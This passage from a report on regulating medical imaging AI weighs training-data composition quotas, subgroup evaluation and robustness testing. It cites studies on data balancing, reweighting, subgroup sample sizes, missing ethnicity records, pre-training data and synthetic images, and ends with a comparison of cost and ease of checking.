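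|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best. The table supports this for white patients, whose results were better with recalibration in every row. For Black patients, recalibration improved the median result but worsened the best and worst results. A likely reason is that a set of 200 patients contains few from small groups, so recalibration mostly fits the majority.

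The team also found that adding data from the best hospital without recalibration gave better results than adding data from the worst hospital with recalibration. But they identified the best hospital from the test results, which a developer wouldn't have when choosing. The top row therefore shows the results a developer would get by choosing perfectly.

### Evidence that balancing works

The strongest evidence for balancing comes from outside medicine. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with methods meant to improve results for the worst-served group. One of the simplest methods was to discard data from the larger groups until all groups matched the smallest in size. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard tests.

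| Test | All data, ordinary training | Equal groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photos of celebrities | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Land birds and water birds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Contradictions between sentences | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

On three of the four tests, discarding data to make the groups equal in size worked about as well as group-robust training. In the celebrity dataset, the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 photos, so equalizing the groups left only about 5,500 of the 162,770 photos. The worst-served group still gained six points. Idrissi and colleagues therefore question the advice to "just collect more data" when the aim is to protect the worst-served group.

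In their experiments, a group was a combination of a trait and the correct answer, such as blond men. In the original photos, 24% of women and 2% of men were blond, so a model could do well by assuming that men aren't blond. Making the groups equal in size removed that clue, because half of each sex was then blond. Equalizing only the numbers of men and women would have left the percentages unchanged, and the model could still have used them. The same problem arose in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment.

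This difference helps explain why Alloula and colleagues saw so little effect from changing the shares of men and women in chest X-ray data. They left the disease rate within each sex unchanged.

Later work supports the value of balance. In last-layer retraining, a developer trains a model normally and then retrains its final layer on data held back from the initial training. Researchers had found that this helped the worst-served group even when the held-back data seemed as imbalanced as the rest. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that retraining sharply raised worst-group accuracy when the held-back data had better group balance than the training data, but gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the gains came from a quirk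 of how networks learn.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them. Choosing the model with the best average accuracy, instead of the best worst-group accuracy, lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Balancing the data had raised it by about five points on average. This is a reason to measure performance by group, even for developers who also balance their data.

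### Is an equal split the best one?

Even where balance helps, an exactly equal split may be unnecessary. Pan and colleagues calculated that, for an idealised classifier, many mixes are almost as good as an equal one. They also trained image and text models on four non-medical datasets, using 343 mixes of four groups for each dataset. Many unequal mixes performed as well as the equal split, and some did better.

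They also worked out which change in the mix would raise average group accuracy fastest. That change often differed from moving straight towards equal shares, especially when almost all the examples had the same label, as in a screening dataset of mostly healthy people. In one bird experiment, duplicating images to make the groups equal in size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. Aiming for the calculated mix instead raised it to 54.1%.

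That example favors the method, because the team chose starting mixes where its theory predicted a large advantage. The method also needs an estimate of how easily the model can separate the groups, and the calculations become difficult with many groups. But Pan and colleagues also replaced the equal split with their calculated mix in four last-layer retraining methods, and worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved. A developer with too few patients from one group may therefore not need to bring that group up to the size of the others.

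### When balancing adds missed cases

A developer can also balance data by *reweighting*, which makes some existing patients count for more during training and others for less. One common method gives each patient the weight

w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated data with accurate labels. In one scenario, a minority made up 20% of patients and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. The overall rate was 10.7%, so each sick minority patient received a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, and each sick majority patient a weight of 1.07. The method made the disease equally common in both groups by making sick minority patients count for less.

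The false negative rate for the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which means about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that change came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a test that reported only the average would not have shown the harm.

When the minority had the lower disease rate, reweighting reduced its false negative rate by 11.2 points. Reweighting can therefore help or harm a small group, depending on which group has the higher disease rate.

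When Idrissi and colleagues equalized the groups, they also removed differences in outcome rates between them. This helped because the low share of blond men was a misleading clue for classifying the men who were blond. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, the minority did have more disease, and the model needed that information to find the minority's cases. It can be hard to know which situation applies to real records. If doctors screen a minority less often for postpartum depression, the minority's recorded rate will be too low, and reweighting may partly correct the error.

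### Three ways to reach the same share

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 50 of them from one group, and a rule requires the group to supply 20% of the training data. The developer could recruit 188 more patients from the group at the same hospital, add records of 188 from another hospital, or count each of the existing 50 patients 4.75 times. Each method brings the group's share to 20%, but they give the model different information.

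New patients from the hospital help the most. In the scaling law with σ² = 1 and p = 0.5, adding them cuts the group's first term from 0.14 to 0.065. Which patients the developer adds also matters, as results from Rikhye and colleagues' skin classifier show. If the model's features hardly differ between groups, as with the sexes in chest X-rays, new patients from another group could help almost as much.

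Data from borrowed patients can provide the same benefit if their disease looks the same and their hospital records it the same way. That was true of the genetic frequency data but is less true of intensive care records, which is probably why Tan and colleagues' results varied so much.

Reweighting leaves the developer with the same 50 people. It can stop a model from relying on a misleading link between group and outcome, but it can't show the model a form of the disease that none of the 50 had. It can also move errors from one group to another.

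Even new local patients help only if their labels are accurate. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes breast-density models trained on mammograms with deliberately wrong labels for images from one manufacturer. When those images were the majority, the model identified 89.8% of their positive cases if the team set its threshold using correctly labelled images, but 51.8% if that set also contained wrong labels. A small set of carefully checked labels may therefore be more useful than a much larger set of unreliable ones.

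None of these experiments involved a group as distinctive as infants. The chest X-ray study only divided patients at age 60. Infants have large thymuses, so a model's features would probably differ greatly between infants and adults with the same diagnosis. If so, the latent separation hypothesis predicts a large benefit from adding infant X-rays. A developer could check for this difference by running infant X-rays through a model trained on adults and measuring how far the infants' features are from those of adults with the same diagnosis. A reliable measurement would require X-rays from enough infants with and without disease.

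## Can a regulator specify and check the right data?

Even when more data from a group would make a product safer for that group, a regulator has to name the group before it can require the data. It then has to decide how many people are enough and check whether the developer has data from that many.

### Naming the groups in advance

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups that nobody had named. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays from a public collection with more than 80 kinds of information about patients and images. Across groups defined by recorded traits, such as sex, age and race, the model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. A clustering algorithm sorted the test images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and image features from a second, non-medical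 model. Across those groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%.

The groups differed most in how technicians had taken the image, for example from the front or the side. Pacific Islander was the only ethnic category significantly associated with any group. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy had unusually many patients with pacemakers, a trait few people drafting a rule would think to list. Two other groups had similar recorded traits, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

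The wider range of accuracy partly reflects how common the condition was in each group, from 8% to 61% of images. Overall, the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly identified 94% of the other images as negative. If those rates held in every group, accuracy would still range from 90% down to 65%. AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, differed significantly in only one group, and that group consisted mostly of images the model had scored as positive. The study is therefore better evidence about which features separate the groups than about how much worse the model performs on some of them.

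A search like this needs a finished model, so it comes too late for a rule about what goes into the training data. An evaluation requirement can include one, and a developer who finds a group the model serves badly can then collect data for that group. Without such a search, all three kinds of rule depend on someone's list of groups or conditions, except where software can decline unfamiliar images.

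Checking the wrong traits can also give false reassurance. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used simulated patient records to test a tool that diagnoses why a model treats groups unequally. The tool found the right cause in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers had it check the wrong columns of data, it failed in all 48 cases and produced no warning.

### How quickly groups multiply

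Every patient belongs to several groups at once. If sex, age (above or below 60), ethnic category, scanner type and imaging view each have two values, they make 2⁵, or 32, combinations, which statisticians call cells. Ten such traits make 1,024 cells.

The cells also differ greatly in size. If each trait's rarer value occurs in 20% of patients and the five traits are independent, only 0.032% of patients have all five rarer values, or about three patients in a dataset of 10,000.

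Checking one trait at a time requires data from far fewer people but can hide a failure. Suppose a model catches 95% of disease in young men and older women, but 75% in older men and young women. If the four groups are the same size, it catches 85% in men, women, young people and older people, so comparing results by sex or age alone doesn't reveal the gap.

Auditors leave out the smallest groups. *meval* (2025) describes software for this kind of analysis that lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many traits they combine. These limits are statistically reasonable, but a group with too few patients to test a model on often has too few to train it on as well.

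### How many patients a test needs

Let s be the sensitivity a developer expects and d the margin of error it will accept. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of people with the disease that the test needs is roughly

n = 1.96² · s · (1 − s) / d²

With s = 0.85 and d = 0.05, that is 196 cases. If 2% of people have the disease, the developer has to recruit 196/0.02 = 9,800 people from the group to find that many. The last column of the table assumes 32 cells of equal size.

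| Margin of error | People with the disease, per group | People to recruit at 2% prevalence | For 32 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 2,450 | 78,400 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 9,800 | 313,600 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 27,250 | 872,000 |

By comparison, the British breast-screening study had about 116,000 women.

Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes even more people. Suppose the true sensitivity is 85% in one group and 80% in the other. A study would need about 900 sick people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which means recruiting about 45,000 people per group at the same prevalence.

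Few datasets come close to having enough cases in every subgroup. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes 54,706 screening mammograms, of which 2.12%, or about 1,160, are positive. If those positive images were split evenly across 32 cells, each cell would have about 36, giving a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two models rank patients, but only 57 of its 156 clinical subgroups were large enough for the comparison.

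A small test can also be wrong by more than its confidence interval suggests. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), 51 real images from one group gave an AUC of 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.93. A larger set of 211 images gave 0.78, which is below that interval. Oximeter tests had the same problem, with devices passing or failing depending on which volunteers took part.

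### What enriched sampling saves and what it distorts

A developer can avoid most of this recruitment by looking for sick people directly, for example in a hospital's cancer records. Statisticians call this *enriched sampling*. With 196 sick and 196 healthy people in each group, the developer needs 392 people per group instead of 9,800, and 12,544 across all 32 groups instead of 313,600.

In principle, sensitivity and specificity survive enrichment, but the share of alarms that are correct does not, as the enlarged hearts in the Korean study showed. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, that share is 89% if half the test patients are sick and 15% at a prevalence of 2%. Anyone who knows the true prevalence, π, can correct the figure:

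share of correct alarms = sensitivity · π / (sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π))

A second distortion, which is harder to remove, arises because patients in a hospital's cancer records tend to have more advanced disease than people whose cancer a screening programme would find. Suppose a model detects 95% of large tumours and 75% of small ones. If half the tumours in the enriched test are large, its measured sensitivity is 85%. If only a fifth are large in the screening programme, its sensitivity there is 79%. The developer can adjust for this difference only if someone recorded the size of the tumours.

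Enriching a training set can also create shortcuts like those the pneumonia models learned, for example if the extra sick patients from one ethnic group all come from a cancer centre.

### When nobody recorded the trait

All these calculations assume that the developer knows which group each patient belongs to, but often it doesn't. The figures in the table come from *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, and *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers eye-imaging products on the market.

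| What the review examined | Age reported | Sex reported | Race or ethnicity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 datasets for validating eye-imaging AI | 52% | 51% | 21% |
| 118 studies of AI for cancer | 51% | 58% | 5% |
| 24 Alzheimer's datasets | 88% | 63% | 50% |

Diabetes data seem to have similar gaps. In *Glucose-ML* (2025), a collection of diabetes datasets for AI research, 40% of the datasets report race or ethnicity. None includes children or adolescents, although type 1 diabetes often affects them.

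Patients' race and ethnicity records may be missing or wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that a New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on record for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients who entered their own, 66.5% chose different categories from those in their records. Clerks sometimes guess from a patient's name or appearance. In one project to build a shared intensive care dataset, some hospitals offered more than 100 ethnic subcategories. Some had a single "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick every category that applied, so their counts of multiracial patients aren't comparable.

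Such errors tend to hide the gaps that an audit is meant to find. In the worked example, groups A and B have error rates of 5% and 20%. If a fifth of the patients recorded as group B really belong to group A, the measured error rate for group B is 17%, and the measured gap is at most 12 points instead of 15.

A developer can't show that its dataset covers an ethnic group if it isn't allowed to record ethnicity, or if it buys data from hospitals that never asked. Article 4a gives developers in the EU a legal basis for using sensitive data to look for bias, but that doesn't help if ethnicity was never recorded. A rule about equipment is easier to check, because the scanner usually writes its details into the image file. In Bissoto and colleagues' X-rays, the way technicians took the image mattered more than ethnicity.

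### Products built on general-purpose models

Some newer medical products run on a general-purpose model from another company. The device maker chooses its own fine-tuning and test data but usually can't inspect the *pre-training data*, the much larger collection from which the model first learned, so it relies on what the model's developer discloses.

A rule on the composition of training data is hard to apply when a device maker builds on a model bought from someone else, because the maker can document the origin of only the data it holds. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer's data practices to cover "the origin of data", but it doesn't specify whether this duty extends to the pre-training data of a purchased model.

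Team-NB, the association of device assessors, says in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will need lawful access to manufacturers' datasets and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented datasets for extra testing. Assessors won't find pre-training data in a manufacturer's datasets if the manufacturer has never seen it, but testing on independent data works regardless of what data the product was trained on.

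Under the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, a model's developer could choose to give the agency confidential information in a *master file*. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to tell the drug company what is in it, but the FDA still needs to know. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

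In February 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on products built on language models. Participants wanted regulators to classify a product by the risk its outputs pose to patients, rather than focus solely on how the model works, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The document summarises the discussion and doesn't set MHRA policy.

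The model's developer may also update it after the device is on sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency has also asked how manufacturers can detect such updates, according to Covington. Inspecting the old training data would reveal nothing about the new version, but the manufacturer can repeat the same patient tests.

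Undisclosed pre-training data also make a model harder to evaluate, because nobody can rule out that the data include the test patients. Of the 192 datasets in the review of eye-imaging products, 45% came from public or pre-existing research collections. The internet data used to train a general-purpose model may include some public images and their diagnoses, which would inflate the model's score. Testing such a model fairly requires patients whose data have never been online.

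### Filling a quota from one convenient site

A developer can meet a quota without gaining much variety in its data. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Many researchers later reuse the datasets from these competitions. The median task used data from one centre and two devices. American data appeared in 70% of tasks, and African data in 1%.

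A company could meet a quota for patients of African ancestry by recruiting all of them at one American teaching hospital. Those patients may not represent people in rural Uganda, where the body mass index score performed poorly. The regulator could require three sites for each group, but 32 groups would then require 96 separate samples.

Including a group in the data also doesn't ensure that anyone checks how well the model performs for that group. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* cites a review that found 22 studies whose training data included at least 10% skin of colour. None of them reported performance by skin type.

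### Filling a quota with synthetic patients

Image generators offer a cheaper way to fill a gap in training data. Article 10 doesn't specify whether synthetic patients count towards making a dataset representative. The question also matters for privacy, since Article 4a allows developers to use real ethnicity records only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested synthetic images on software that detects COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They scored the software on ten groups defined by age and sex, using a measure that gives guessing a 0 and a perfect classifier a 1.

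| Training data | Score in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| 58,499 real image slices | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.33 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real | 0.52 |

The models in the last two rows used almost the same data in a different order. An inspector who counted images would see no difference between the two datasets, yet one model scored more than three times as high as the other in its worst-served group.

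The result in the last row took more than 585 real slices, because the generator had been trained on 62,829 others. A developer without those couldn't have built it. The generator was also poor at producing images of patients of a given age. When the team asked for one of five age bands, a separate classifier recognised the right band in about a third of the images, compared with a fifth by guessing. The classifier may be partly at fault, but a quota filled with such images might add few recognisably elderly patients.

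Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic images as test data. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, the synthetic set gave a better estimate of the model's performance than the small real set did, with an average error of 0.08 against 0.18. In larger groups the synthetic set did worse, with an error of 0.18 against 0.07. The team measured these errors against a large real test set, but roughly 70% of that set came from the images it had used to train the generator. The synthetic patients were therefore partly copies of the patients they were meant to represent, which makes the method look better than it is.

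Counting slices also overstates how many people the data covers. The full dataset has 168,694 slices from 1,718 patients, or about 98 each, so a group with 200 slices may contain only two patients.

Other results are encouraging but modest. In the CompDiff study, synthetic images cut the average error in AUC estimates from 0.074 to 0.023 across nine rare groups with 6 to 47 real test images each. For chest X-rays, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic images reduced the gaps between groups on outside data by 16% on average. In the published version, the gap in missed disease between groups defined by sex and race fell from 26 to 21 percentage points on one dataset.

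A regulator who counts images could record progress on dark skin without evidence that a classifier diagnoses it any better. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) added 808 synthetic images of dark skin to a public collection of 17,728, which raised the share of dark skin from 8% to 12%. The generator's training data included only eight real examples of moles or melanomas on Fitzpatrick type V skin. After the images were added, the classifier's accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, but its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and the test set used after the addition was partly synthetic. Software that outlines lesions improved slightly on real images. The team reported no results by skin tone and had no dermatologist check the synthetic images.

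### Who can afford to comply

A large company can pay hospitals for rare cases, but a small one often has to start from public data, much of which is restricted. In Reinke and colleagues' survey, 81% of competition datasets were nominally public, but organisers had to approve access to 20%, and 9% came with limits such as excluding participants from certain countries. Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use made up 44% of all licences. A start-up that wanted to add a missing group might therefore find suitable images but not be allowed to build a product with them.

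Strict rules could also harm patients in poorer countries. A developer there may have only one hospital's records, few digital archives and no budget to collect data from 9,800 people per group. If the developer can't sell its product in richer markets, local patients will depend on imported software. A product built for Europe can comply with Article 10 without data from any African patients, and its maker can then sell it to African hospitals.

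Regulators could reduce the cost by assembling one good test set and running every product on it. The public would then pay once to find 196 sick people per group, instead of each company paying to find its own. The test set would have to stay secret and change over time so that developers couldn't tune their products to it.

### Cost, timing and ease of checking

| | Composition rule | Evaluation requirement | Robustness requirement |
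|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Labelled data for every named group. How much is enough depends on the model. | About 200 sick patients per group for a margin of 5 points, and more to compare groups. Repeated after each major change. | A test for each condition as well as each group. Cheaper where developers can simulate the condition. |
| Timing | Before training, so before any patient is at risk. | After training, then again at each hospital. | After training, then again when an unforeseen condition appears. |
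| Ease of checking | Easy to count if hospitals recorded the trait. Impossible for undisclosed pre-training data. | Needs independent patients with known traits and diagnoses, but works without access to the training data. | Easy for simulated changes and refusals. Hard for conditions with no data. |

All three also need people to do the checking. In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hold back the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). An overstretched reviewer may settle for counting patients instead of running a clinical test.
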